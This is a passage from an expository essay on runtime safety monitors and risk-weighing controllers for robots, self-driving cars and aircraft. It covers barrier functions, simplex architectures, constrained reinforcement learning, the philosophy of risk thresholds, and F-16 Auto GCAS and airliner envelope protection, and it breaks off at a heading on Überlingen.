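A poor choice of barrier function can make the condition useless. The obvious choice in the example, the distance to the obstacle h = −x, has a rate of change of −v, which does not contain the acceleration u. Changing u has no immediate effect on how fast the distance shrinks, so the filter can't enforce the condition even with unlimited braking. The original h avoids this problem because it includes speed.

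Actuator limits are harder to deal with. With the original h, full braking keeps h constant, so the filter always has a solution, but only because engineers calculated h for brakes of strength 1. Suppose wear has halved that strength. At x = −1 and v = 1, the machine now needs the whole remaining metre to stop, so it should brake immediately. The filter with α(h) = 4h still allows full acceleration, which makes a collision inevitable, yet the program stays feasible for about another third of a second.

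Safety limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, the boundary of its permitted airspace. One experimental system with separate monitors deals with the most urgent danger first, so it may avoid the ground by crossing the geofence. A single monitor that handles both limits might find a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but would take longer and cost more to develop. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller in case a filter finds no solution.

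Researchers disagree about whether filters prevent chattering. Hobbs and colleagues say that filters eliminate it because their commands are smoother. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), reviewing the alternatives in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, warn that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn a filter's constraints on and off repeatedly. Noise probably explains much of the difference, since the tutorial's example assumes that the monitor knows the machine's position and speed exactly.

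Another way to respect actuator limits is to mix the primary and backup commands. If the primary command is +1 and the backup command is −1, mixing three parts backup with one part primary gives −0.5. The machine can carry out any such mixture because it lies between two commands that are within the actuator limits. In the simplest version, a fixed formula increases the backup's share as the machine approaches the edge of the safe set. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) simulated this method on the same position-and-speed example. The machine stayed safe but oscillated at that edge.

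Their own method calculates the smallest share of the backup command that meets the barrier conditions. They tested it on a simulated aircraft flying at 200 metres per second, with a primary controller set to steer towards a point beyond a geofence. The backup controller banked the aircraft at 45 degrees into a circle, which at that speed has a radius of about 4 kilometres. The fixed formula kept the aircraft inside the fence but made it roll back and forth, while the new method let it follow the boundary smoothly. The new method also solved only 24 equations of motion at each step, compared with 72 for a standard filter that uses a backup controller, and needed no optimisation program. However, it can only mix the two commands it receives. If the primary controller flies straight ahead and the backup turns left, it cannot steer the aircraft to the right to escape.

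### Using a backup controller that engineers have not verified

The simplex proof depends on a verified backup controller, which can be hard to design for a machine with complicated movements. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking the backup controller's plans while the machine runs.

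At each step, the backup controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the primary controller's desired command and should end in a condition the machine can hold indefinitely. The monitor simulates the sequence. If the sequence is safe, the monitor stores it and sends the first command to the machine. If the next proposal is unsafe or arrives too late, the machine follows the rest of the stored sequence. Both controllers can fail without causing an accident if the machine starts with one safe sequence and the monitor's model is accurate.

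A monitor that rejected every new proposal could keep this system safe, but it would make the primary controller useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the primary controller keeps control throughout if its commands always leave a way to recover and the other two components work ideally.

In one simulation, 12 robots started around a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The monitor rejected ten proposals, and every robot still reached its target. The closest any two robots came to each other was 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7.

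A harder test used simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The backup controller was a compressed neural-network version of a collision-avoidance system that engineers had analysed mostly with two aircraft. When it controlled three aircraft without the monitor, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other. The monitor kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required minimum of 1,500 feet. With 15 aircraft, the unmonitored system caused a collision, while the monitored aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

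With four aircraft, the system was already safe without the monitor and kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. Adding the monitor reduced the minimum distance to 1,600 feet, because it let the aircraft fly more directly and intervened only when necessary. A safety margin of half a foot, or even 100 feet, is enough when the model predicts the aircraft's movements exactly, but real aircraft would need a larger one.

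Computing speed is another obstacle to using the method on real aircraft. The simulation ran on a laptop at about 55 times real time for each aircraft. If it handled 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead within each two-second decision period. Faster code or parallel computing would help. When the monitor runs out of time, the aircraft follow their stored sequence, so the result is more interventions rather than a collision.

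### Training a controller behind a monitor

In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error, a monitor that blocks dangerous actions is often called a shield. In one common version, engineers write safety rules in a formal logic, and software uses the rules and a model of the machine to build a shield that corrects any action that would break the rules. This version needs a finite number of states and actions, so engineers have to divide continuous quantities such as speed into bands. If training uses only the corrected actions, the controller may not learn to avoid the dangerous ones. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance an inverted pendulum, replacing each dangerous action with a safe one and using only the replacement for training. When they tested the controllers without a shield, all 1,000 runs led to a dangerous action, after about 15 steps on average.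 They also tried recording each dangerous action with a heavy penalty while still blocking it, and none of those controllers' 1,000 test runs led to a dangerous action.

This result suggests that a controller trained behind a shield may come to depend on it, which would make every missed intervention more serious. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex architecture instead uses interventions to improve the primary controller. While the backup controller runs the machine, the primary controller keeps generating commands that the machine doesn't carry out. A simulation predicts the effect of each command, and training penalises any that would have triggered the monitor. The simplex proof covers any primary controller, so this retraining can happen while the machine is operating.

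Phan and colleagues ran the simulated rover from 10,000 starting positions, and the monitor intervened in 456 runs. They then tested the primary controller on its own from 1,000 positions, before and after retraining. Retraining reduced the runs in which it proposed a command that would have triggered the monitor from 100 to 8, and increased the runs in which it reached its target from 865 to 970. About 71,000 retraining updates helped more than continuing the original training with 3 million more samples. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the controller may have learned this course better than it learned to avoid obstacles in general.

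The second main test simulated an artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. No controller can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it, so the backup controller turns the pump off when blood sugar might fall too low. Before retraining, the primary controller gave a dangerous dose in all 1,000 test runs, and afterwards it gave one in none. Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained the original controller, so this is better evidence that retraining can repair a bad controller than that it can improve a good one.

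### From simulation to a real robot

Jäger and colleagues tested a simplex monitor on a physical robot designed to deliver parcels in cities. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. It had two backup controllers, one that could recover from a wider range of positions and one that recovered faster. The monitor could start a recovery with the slower controller and switch to the faster one once that was safe. The researchers injected faults into the primary controller's steering to trigger the monitor.

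The first tests used an idealised simulation, in which the robot moved exactly as the monitor's model predicted. Predicting one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. In four sets of 1,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path.

The researchers then ran tests in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and later on the physical robot. They also tried longer predictions, in which the monitor checked whether a backup controller could recover if the primary controller's current command continued for up to 0.75 seconds. The table gives the greatest distance from the path in tests on circular tracks.

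| Prediction time | Realistic simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The real robot strayed more than 11 metres with the monitor that had always kept it within the limit in the idealised simulation. Predicting half a second ahead was enough in the realistic simulation, but the real robot still broke the limit three times, each time with both backup controllers available. Only predicting 0.75 seconds ahead kept it within 1 metre in every configuration.

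The problem was that the monitor's model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Computing speed was adequate, as the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 at worst, well within the 50 available. Looking further ahead gave the monitor enough margin to cope with the omitted effects, but the researchers found the right prediction time by experiment, and the safety proof does not cover those effects. They suggest adding them to the model so that a future proof can.

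Finally, they let a neural network trained on recordings of human driving steer the robot along an urban test track, with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds. Excluding the starts and ends of the runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path and the longest intervention lasted 1.05 seconds. The three runs show that the monitor can work with a learned controller on a real robot, but they are too few to tell us much about how often it would fail.

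## The case for weighing safety against performance in one controller

A monitor that intervenes at the last safe moment does not factor in the drawbacks of intervening. In the earlier example of a car heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, the monitor starts braking 33.3 metres from the wall, at the full 6 metres per second squared. A controller that planned for the wall from the start could brake half as hard from 66.7 metres. The gentler stop takes 1.7 seconds longer, which is probably worth it for a bus full of standing passengers but may not be for a load of gravel. To choose between the two stops, a controller has to compare time, comfort and risk in the same calculation, which is why supporters of the weighing view want safety included in it.

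### Costs, probability limits and hard constraints

The simplest way to do this is to penalise harm. The controller then minimises, for example, travel time plus a penalty multiplied by the probability of a collision. The delivery vehicle that lost 10,000 points for a collision worked this way. One advantage is that the controller still takes risk into account when the machine is well within its limits. A monitor that requires 1.5 metres between a car and a cyclist will accept a gap of 1.6 metres even if the next lane is empty, whereas a controller that penalises harm can reduce the expected penalty by moving over.

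Designers can instead set a limit on the probability of a violation and let the controller perform as well as it can within that limit. This suits a task such as landing a spacecraft, where no command guarantees success. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) how a learning controller can handle such a limit. It scores a failure as 1 and everything else as 0, so the expected total is roughly the probability of failure. The two differ because these algorithms usually give less weight to later events. If each step counts for 1 percent less than the one before, a crash after 100 steps adds only 0.37 to the total.

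Model predictive control can treat safety limits as hard constraints. At every step, the controller uses a model of the machine to plan its commands for the next few seconds, choosing the best plan that stays within the limits. It carries out the first command, then plans again. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control* is a recent attempt to combine this method with reinforcement learning for self-driving cars (*SRMPC*, 2025).

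Hard constraints give safety the same absolute priority over performance that a safety filter does. The designers give up the separate safety component, since one planner and one model handle both safety and performance. If no plan meets every constraint, many designs allow a violation at a heavy penalty, and the controller again weighs safety against performance.

### The price of a limit

The usual mathematical framework for a learning controller with limits is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each action. The constrained version adds a cost for each action and a limit, d, on the expected total cost. The controller looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

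maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected total reward and C the expected total cost. The standard method replaces the limit with a penalty λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximises

J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the "price" of violating the constraint.

Suppose a delivery vehicle can drive cautiously, taking 100 seconds per trip and causing one collision per million trips, or briskly, taking 90 seconds and causing six per million. The developers set a limit of three collisions per million trips. The table shows the travel time plus the expected penalty for each driving style at three values of λ. The controller chooses the style with the lower total.

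| Penalty per collision (λ) | Cautious | Brisk | Controller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million seconds | 101 | 96 | Brisk |
| 2 million seconds | 102 | 102 | Either |
| 3 million seconds | 103 | 108 | Cautious |

Designers don't have to guess the right penalty, λ, because the training algorithm raises it when collisions exceed the limit and lowers it when they are below. Here λ settles around 2 million. At that value, the controller can meet the limit exactly by driving briskly on 40 percent of trips, which saves an average of four seconds. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that this method is guaranteed to find the best policy within the limit, given infinite data, but real training runs have only finite data.

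Calculating the exchange rate between collisions and time also shows people what their limit implies. Relaxing it from three collisions per million trips to four would save another two seconds per trip, so the developers are in effect trading one collision for about 23 days of saved time. If one collision in 100 were fatal, they would be trading a life for a little over six years of shorter deliveries. Most people would find that appalling and tell the vehicle to drive cautiously on every trip. A monitor's threshold implies an exchange rate too, but nobody needs to calculate it before installing the monitor. Making the tradeoff explicit is probably the best practical argument for the weighing view.

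### Changing the goal and leaving the command alone

Reference governors fall somewhere between weighing and overriding. In many machines, one component sets a goal, called a reference, such as a position for a robot arm, and another computes the motor commands to reach it. *Integrated Adaptive Control and Reference Governors for Constrained Systems with State-Dependent Uncertainties* (2022) describes the governor as an add-on that changes the reference where necessary to keep a well-designed control system within its limits. The governor does not alter the computed motor commands.

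For example, suppose an arm is at rest at 0 centimetres, with a wall at 110. A planner commands it to move to 100, but its controller overshoots by 20 percent of any move, so the arm would swing towards 120 and hit the wall. The governor instead sends the controller a reference of 91 centimetres, and the arm peaks at 109.2. Once the arm has settled, the governor raises the reference to 100. The remaining move is only 9 centimetres, so the arm peaks at 101.8 before settling at the planner's target.

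The governor only applies a reference that would keep the machine safe if held constant from then on. Engineers work out in advance which combinations of state and reference have this property. At each step, a common type of governor picks the safe reference closest to the desired one, and if no new reference is safe, it can keep the old one. *Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments* (2026) extends the method to safe regions with awkward shapes, such as a room with an obstacle in the middle.

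Like a runtime monitor, a governor is a separate component that puts safety first. But it has to predict how the controller will respond to a reference, and it can't do that for a learned controller whose behaviour nobody understands. It is more useful when an untrusted planner sets goals for a trusted controller.

### When every option carries some risk

The line between safe and unsafe states is clear for a wall at a known distance, but not in traffic, where a pedestrian on the pavement could step out at any time. A car that refused every risk of a collision would never drive at all, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

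Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes. Route A has a 1 in a million chance of seriously harming someone and a performance value of 100. Route B has a 0.9 in a million chance and a value of 60. If safety has absolute priority, the robot must take B. It would also have to choose a third route with a 0.89 in a million chance and a value of 1 over B, since any reduction in risk outweighs any loss of performance.

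A controller that weighs the two compares the 40 units it would lose on route B with the harm it would avoid. The risks differ by 0.1 in a million, so the routes are equally good when harm costs

40 / 0.0000001 = 400 million units

The controller picks A unless harm is weighted at more than 400 million units. Someone who considers an injury worse than that can enter a higher figure, and the controller will pick B. The weighing view allows a very high value for safety, as long as it is finite.

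Philosophers have studied the same problem in moral theories that forbid certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls it "implausibly fanatical" to rank options first by their probability of breaking such a rule and only then by other considerations. It points out that people are allowed to drive a friend to the airport even though they might hit a pedestrian.

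Absolute priority also conflicts with continuity, one of the axioms behind expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Continuity requires that if an option is wrong, it remains wrong when the probabilities change very slightly. Suppose both routes carried a risk of exactly 1.0 in a million. They would be equally safe, so the robot should take A for its higher value, and taking B would be wrong. If B then became safer by one part in a billion, absolute priority would require the robot to take B.

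A defender of absolute priority can reject the axiom, as theories with infinite values generally do. But the jump is a practical problem for a controller because its estimates of such small risks are bound to be noisy. Its choice of route would often depend on estimation errors far too small for anyone to care about.

### Thresholds and the adding-up problem

No real monitor minimises risk regardless of the effect on performance. Engineers set a threshold, and the monitor ignores risks below it. This stops tiny risks from overriding performance, but Jackson and Smith (2006) argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that thresholds have trouble with risks that add up, since several risks can each fall below the threshold but together exceed it.

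In their example, two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. A moral theory permits killing someone who intends to kill but never someone who is innocent, and nobody is sure whether these skiers know what they are doing. Say the theory allows a shot if the chance of innocence is below 10 percent, and that this chance is 6 percent for each skier, independently. Each shot is then permissible. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is

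1 − 0.94² = 11.6 percent

so shooting both is forbidden. Judging each shot separately doesn't solve the problem. If one bullet could kill both skiers, firing it would be forbidden, although firing two bullets would be fine.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, finds serious problems with thresholds and with both alternatives to them. Forbidding any action that might cause a violation would rule out almost everything, and a rule that applies only when a violation is certain would hardly ever apply. In his example of criminal trials, a court that required absolute certainty could never convict anyone, but a justice system with any lower standard of proof will eventually punish innocent people.

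If a vehicle's safety monitor checks each manoeuvre separately, risk can accumulate over a trip without triggering it. Suppose the monitor allows any manoeuvre with a collision risk below 1 in a million. A trip with 50 manoeuvres at 0.9 in a million each has a total risk of about 45 in a million, but the monitor never intervenes. The result also depends on what counts as a manoeuvre. If overtaking a lorry has a risk of 1.2 in a million, the monitor blocks it, but it would allow the same movement if it were counted as two manoeuvres with a risk of 0.6 in a million each.

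One proposed solution applies the threshold separately to each person at risk. Huemer objects that this favours spreading risk very widely. With a threshold of 1 in a million, it would be acceptable to expose 10 million people to a risk of 0.9 in a million each, which would kill nine of them on average, but not to expose one person to a risk of 1.1 in a million. The adding-up problem also returns whenever the same person is at risk repeatedly.

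Engineers handle this better by limiting the total risk. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours covers any number of manoeuvres. But a controller with a total allowance has to decide how to divide it among manoeuvres. If two manoeuvres each use 4 millionths of risk, and one saves 20 seconds while the other saves 5, the first is the better use of the allowance. The controller saves the most time within its allowance by accepting only manoeuvres that save enough time per unit of risk, and that cut-off is the Lagrange multiplier again. So a controller with a limit on total risk still has to weigh safety against performance, at least below the limit.

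Weighing safety against performance can also produce a risk threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal, by Lazar and Lee-Stronach and separately by Black, to put an upper bound on the total value of less important goods. If performance can never be worth more than 1,000 units and harm counts as a loss of 500 million, no amount of performance justifies a risk above 2 in a million. Such a bound is hard to defend when the lesser good is saving lives, because the hundredth life matters as much as the first, but much easier to defend when it is faster delivery.

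These arguments show that a risk threshold is a poor basic principle, but it may still be a good rule for a machine. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, but they are useful because drivers can follow them and the police can check whether they do.

The people who set the rule are also choosing for a whole fleet. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines a self-driving car approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 percent chance of killing that person, and if it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 percent chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out two deaths, and Thoma thinks this is reasonable for an individual. But over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill 300 people on average, while changing lanes would kill 200, with only about a 0.7 percent chance of killing more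 than 250. She concludes that from the designers' point of view, cars should minimise expected deaths.

Thoma's example shows that a controller sometimes has to compare dangers, which a monitor that only sorts commands into safe and unsafe cannot do. The example doesn't show that saved time should ever be weighed against safety, because both of her options put lives at risk.

### Vehicle planners that weigh risk

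Several research groups have built planners for self-driving cars on these ideas. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, generate many possible paths at each time step and estimate the risk that each path poses to every road user. They define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm depends largely on how abruptly the collision would change a person's velocity, which for road user A is

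Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × relative speed

where m_A and m_B are the masses of the two parties. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian who is standing still at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. A formula fitted to US crash records converts the change into a probability of serious injury.

The planner normally considers only paths below a maximum acceptable risk and picks the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, travel time and discomfort. The risk cost accounts for the average risk to all road users, how unequally they share it, and the worst harm that anyone could suffer. It gives somewhat less weight to people who caused the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules. If every path exceeds the maximum, the planner minimises the risk cost alone. It therefore weighs safety against performance in ordinary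 driving and gives safety priority in an emergency. The maximum applies to each planned path, so it does not limit the total risk of a journey.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, pedestrians and cyclists faced significantly lower risk with their planner than with the selfish one, while the risk to the car was similar. The accidents in the simulations are weaker evidence, because there were few of them and the harm to other road users was about the same with both planners. The simulated road users also never reacted to the car.

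Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise this planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. When the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, that driver is unsure of the car's path even if the planner can predict it. They also say the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. This seems unfair, since its harm formula depends on those differences.

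Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that uses model predictive control to balance risk against travel efficiency. It can minimise the car's risk, other people's risk, or the average of the two. They ran 683 scenarios, varying how well other road users could predict the car. Compared with minimising only the car's risk, minimising the average reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent and raised the car's own by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. Minimising only other people's risk produced the highest total, because the car took on so much risk.

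Considering other people sometimes made the planner less cautious. At a merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its path well, and otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap behind. A fixed minimum gap would have applied equally in both situations. However, the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage, and those drivers did not react to the car.

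Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, put a similar measure of risk into a constrained learning problem. Their controller maximises driving performance while a Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty for risk to people inside and outside the car. It chooses a target speed and position on the road, which conventional controllers carry out. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the training algorithm replays them more often than ordinary ones. On recordings of real traffic, Li and Okhrin report lower risk than the baseline methods while maintaining driving performance. But they predicted the movements of pedestrians and cyclists by adding random noise to the paths these people actually followed. A car on a real street can't know those paths in advance, so its estimates of the risk to these most vulnerable people would probably be worse.

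### Objections to weighing

The main weakness of weighing safety against performance in one controller is that the controller can only weigh the risks it estimates, and those estimates usually come from unverified software. Geisslinger and colleagues, for example, use a neural network to predict where other road users will go.

If harm counts as a loss of 100 million units in the example of the two delivery routes, the robot calculates that route A adds 10 units of expected harm and gains 40 units of value, so it chooses A. But if the true risk of A is 2.0 in a million instead of 1.0, the extra harm is 110 units and A is the wrong choice. Optimisation makes such errors more likely to matter, because a planner that compares hundreds of paths will tend to pick ones whose risk it has underestimated. Raising the penalty for harm helps little when the estimated risk is close to zero. Uber's software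 in Tempe did not predict that the woman would cross the car's path until it was too late, and a heavier penalty for collisions would not have changed that prediction.

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, distinguish people's values, which belong in the objective, from critical needs, which a machine must treat as hard constraints. The machine should be able to meet these needs without relying on probabilities, whatever people do, including under suitably pessimistic assumptions. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that rigid pessimism has often made automation overly conservative, so engineers limit the behaviour they plan for, such as how hard another aircraft can turn. Deciding which behaviour to leave out still requires judging what is unlikely, but engineers make that judgement in advance and can write it down, so it is easier to inspect than a prediction a neural network makes in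 traffic.

Commercial pressure can also influence the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests and leave the final choice to society. They warn that passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them above all else, which gives manufacturers a reason to shift risk onto everyone else, though they don't report a manufacturer doing so. A company could loosen a monitor's threshold for the same reasons. But an inspector can test whether a car stops before a wall, while the effect of doubling one weight among several may only show up over thousands of trips. Publishing the limit and the resulting trade-off between risk and performance would make manipulation easier to spot, though the published trade-off would be only as accurate as the risk estimates behind it.

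Finally, a limit on average risk allows individual trips to exceed it. The delivery vehicle met its limit of three collisions per million trips even though it drove briskly on 40 percent of them, at a risk of six per million. Anyone crossing the road during one of those trips faced twice the permitted risk, however cautiously the vehicle drove on the others. The training method also raises the penalty only after the controller has exceeded the limit, so developers would want the controller to make those mistakes in simulation.

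Developers can target rare disasters by limiting the average cost in, say, the worst 5 percent of cases, but this still allows some violations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead requires the controller to meet its safety condition at every time step. Kushwaha and colleagues consider limits that apply at every step much harder to learn than limits on an average, and say that many developers enforce them with an external safety filter. In their self-driving car example, a learning controller optimises the journey and a separate filter keeps a minimum distance from other vehicles.

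## The case for limited and interruptible authority

The F-16's engineers did not give final authority to its safety monitor, Auto GCAS. They required it, in order of precedence, to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues admit that this order looks odd for a collision-avoidance system, but they consider it critical to pilots' acceptance.

### Why preventing collisions came last

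Auto GCAS, a monitor that pulls a jet away from the ground, could fly it into the ground if the navigation unit misreported which way is up. A roll to "level" could turn the jet upside down, and the pull-up would become a dive. Auto GCAS therefore checks the equipment it depends on and does not act if any of it has failed. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide from a team building open-source versions for other aircraft, gives the general rule that the system does nothing unless it can confirm that acting would make the flight safer.

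A safety monitor on an F-16 can sensibly do nothing by default because the primary controller is nearly always a competent pilot. In the Robotarium, strangers write the code, so a filter that cannot determine what is safe should stop the robots. The ranking therefore suits machines whose primary controller can usually be trusted, and may not suit others.

The rule against interfering came from experience with earlier warning systems. The six that preceded Auto GCAS often annoyed pilots by warning too early, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and some pilots ignored them or switched them off. The accident rate per flight hour did not change. While Auto GCAS was being developed, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off too.

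Engineers designed Auto GCAS to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of ground collision in the historical record. A rival system that could prevent all of them, but sometimes pulled up unnecessarily, would save fewer flights than Auto GCAS if pilots had it switched off on more than 2 percent of the flights that would otherwise crash. Ranking collision avoidance last among a system's priorities can therefore prevent more collisions, provided that pilots can and will switch off a system that interferes with their flying.

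Auto GCAS will not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when the jet is flying too slowly, or when its angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is too high. A landing jet is supposed to approach the ground, and a sudden pull-up beside a tanker could cause a collision. At low speed or a high angle of attack, the manoeuvre might leave the jet out of control. These exclusions mean that a pilot who passes out in a slow jet gets no protection, although the system warns pilots when they are flying too slowly for it to work.

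The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand or switch the system off. The system also has two protection levels, "norm", with safety buffers suited to most flying, and "min", which shrinks the buffers for low-level missions and protects the pilot less.

### The 1.5-second criterion

To decide what counted as interfering, engineers needed to know when pilots would pull up on their own. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a hard recovery at the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre had been. The anxiety ratings helped show whether a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

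The researchers measured the results in "time available", which is how much longer the pilot could wait before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They chose 1.5 seconds as the criterion, so an automatic recovery that starts with less time than this does not count as a nuisance.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) notes that earlier systems used height above the ground. But the same height leaves much less time before impact in a steep, fast dive than in a shallow, slower one. A jet descending at 5 degrees and 400 knots loses about 27 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one diving at 55 degrees and 600 knots loses about 380. A fixed buffer of 380 metres would make low-level flying impossible, and one of 27 metres would be useless in the steep dive.

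The criterion also lets the system distinguish an incapacitated pilot from an aggressive one without monitoring the pilot. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up already, so a jet that is still diving with less than 1.5 seconds available probably has nobody in effective control. Waiting until then restricts the monitor to overriding the pilot only when there is good reason to do so. However, the pilots in the study were diving on purpose and watching the ground, and a pilot who noticed the danger late might react differently.

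Lyons and colleagues later surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about their trust in Auto GCAS. Its ability to avoid false alarms mattered most. The pilots also liked the familiar manoeuvre and the two arrows on the cockpit display that move toward each other as a recovery approaches. The study was small and qualitative, and test pilots see far more of a system's development than squadron pilots do. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots may trust the system too much and fly more recklessly because they expect it to save them. The arrows could make this worse by showing pilots how close they can go before a recovery begins.

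The US Navy has taken false alarms just as seriously. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes a similar system in the Navy's older F/A-18 Hornets that takes over when the pilot no longer has time to respond. The Defense Post reports that 16 of the system's 64 test flights tested whether it would trigger unnecessarily over desert and mountains.

### What the F-16's record can show

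The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023) gives the latest official count of saves by the ground collision avoidance system, 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, which matches Lockheed Martin's count. In December 2026, the company's head in Israel said the system had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Either the system has had no publicly credited save in more than three years or nobody has updated the count.

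Testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries by Auto GCAS in 103 flights without a failure before the system entered service, Air Combat Command reports. If the recoveries were independent, this gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 560 would fail under the same conditions. The Navy has said that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades, and it now plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

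This is good evidence that a monitor with limited authority can save lives, but much weaker evidence that the pilot's power to interrupt it helped. An unconscious pilot cannot interrupt, so a system with final authority would have saved that pilot too. The two designs differ only when the pilot is conscious. A conscious pilot can cancel a false pull-up, but a disoriented one who feels level while banking steeply could cancel a recovery that was about to save the aircraft. We cannot tell from the number of saves how often either has happened.

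The strongest argument for the interrupt is therefore that it improves safety indirectly, by making pilots more willing to use the system. Pilots accepted Auto GCAS partly because they could turn it off, and the system can't prevent crashes if squadrons refuse to fly with it. This argument has little force where the primary controller is software, because software doesn't object to being overridden.

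### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

Many modern airliners have flight-envelope protection, software that keeps the aircraft within limits such as a maximum bank or angle of attack. Pilots can overrule some of these safety monitors but normally can't overrule others.

Airbus uses hard limits, which it introduced on the A320 in 1988. In normal operation, the pilot cannot bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, however far the stick moves. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. If the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can overcome this force and bank further.

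Hard limits help most when a pilot has to react instantly. To escape from terrain, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back and let the computers find the steepest climb that won't stall the wing. A Boeing pilot has to judge this by feel and warnings. When an A320 lost both engines over New York in 2009 and landed on the Hudson River, the captain held the stick fully back in the last seconds without stalling. The NTSB considered the working stall protection helpful, but it also found that the software had reduced the aircraft's response to his final nose-up commands.

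Defenders of soft limits often cite a China Airlines 747 that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered by pulling up at about five times the force of gravity, twice what Airbus would allow, and landed the badly damaged aircraft. A hard limit might have kept them from recovering in time, but envelope protection might also have kept the aircraft from entering the dive. The 747 had neither hard nor soft limits, so the case can't settle the dispute.

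A Lufthansa A321 incident is better evidence against limits that pilots cannot exceed. In November 2014, two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors froze as it climbed out of Bilbao, causing the computers to falsely detect an approaching stall and push the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots levelled off, and they had to keep pulling back on the stick to hold altitude. After consulting engineers on the ground, they switched off part of the air-data system, which disabled the protection. European regulators soon ordered airlines to give A320-family crews a procedure for doing this. The pilots needed a way to disable even a hard limit, and it is better to design one in advance than to improvise it in flight.

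Overall accident rates don't show whether hard or soft limits are safer. Airbus's statistics show far fewer fatal losses of control in the newest generation of airliners than in the one before, but that generation includes both Airbus's hard limits and the 777's soft ones, along with better displays, engines and navigation. A manufacturer's general philosophy is also an unreliable guide to its individual aircraft. Boeing, which gave the 777 soft limits, gave the 737 MAX an automatic nose-down function that contributed to two crashes.

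### Überlingen

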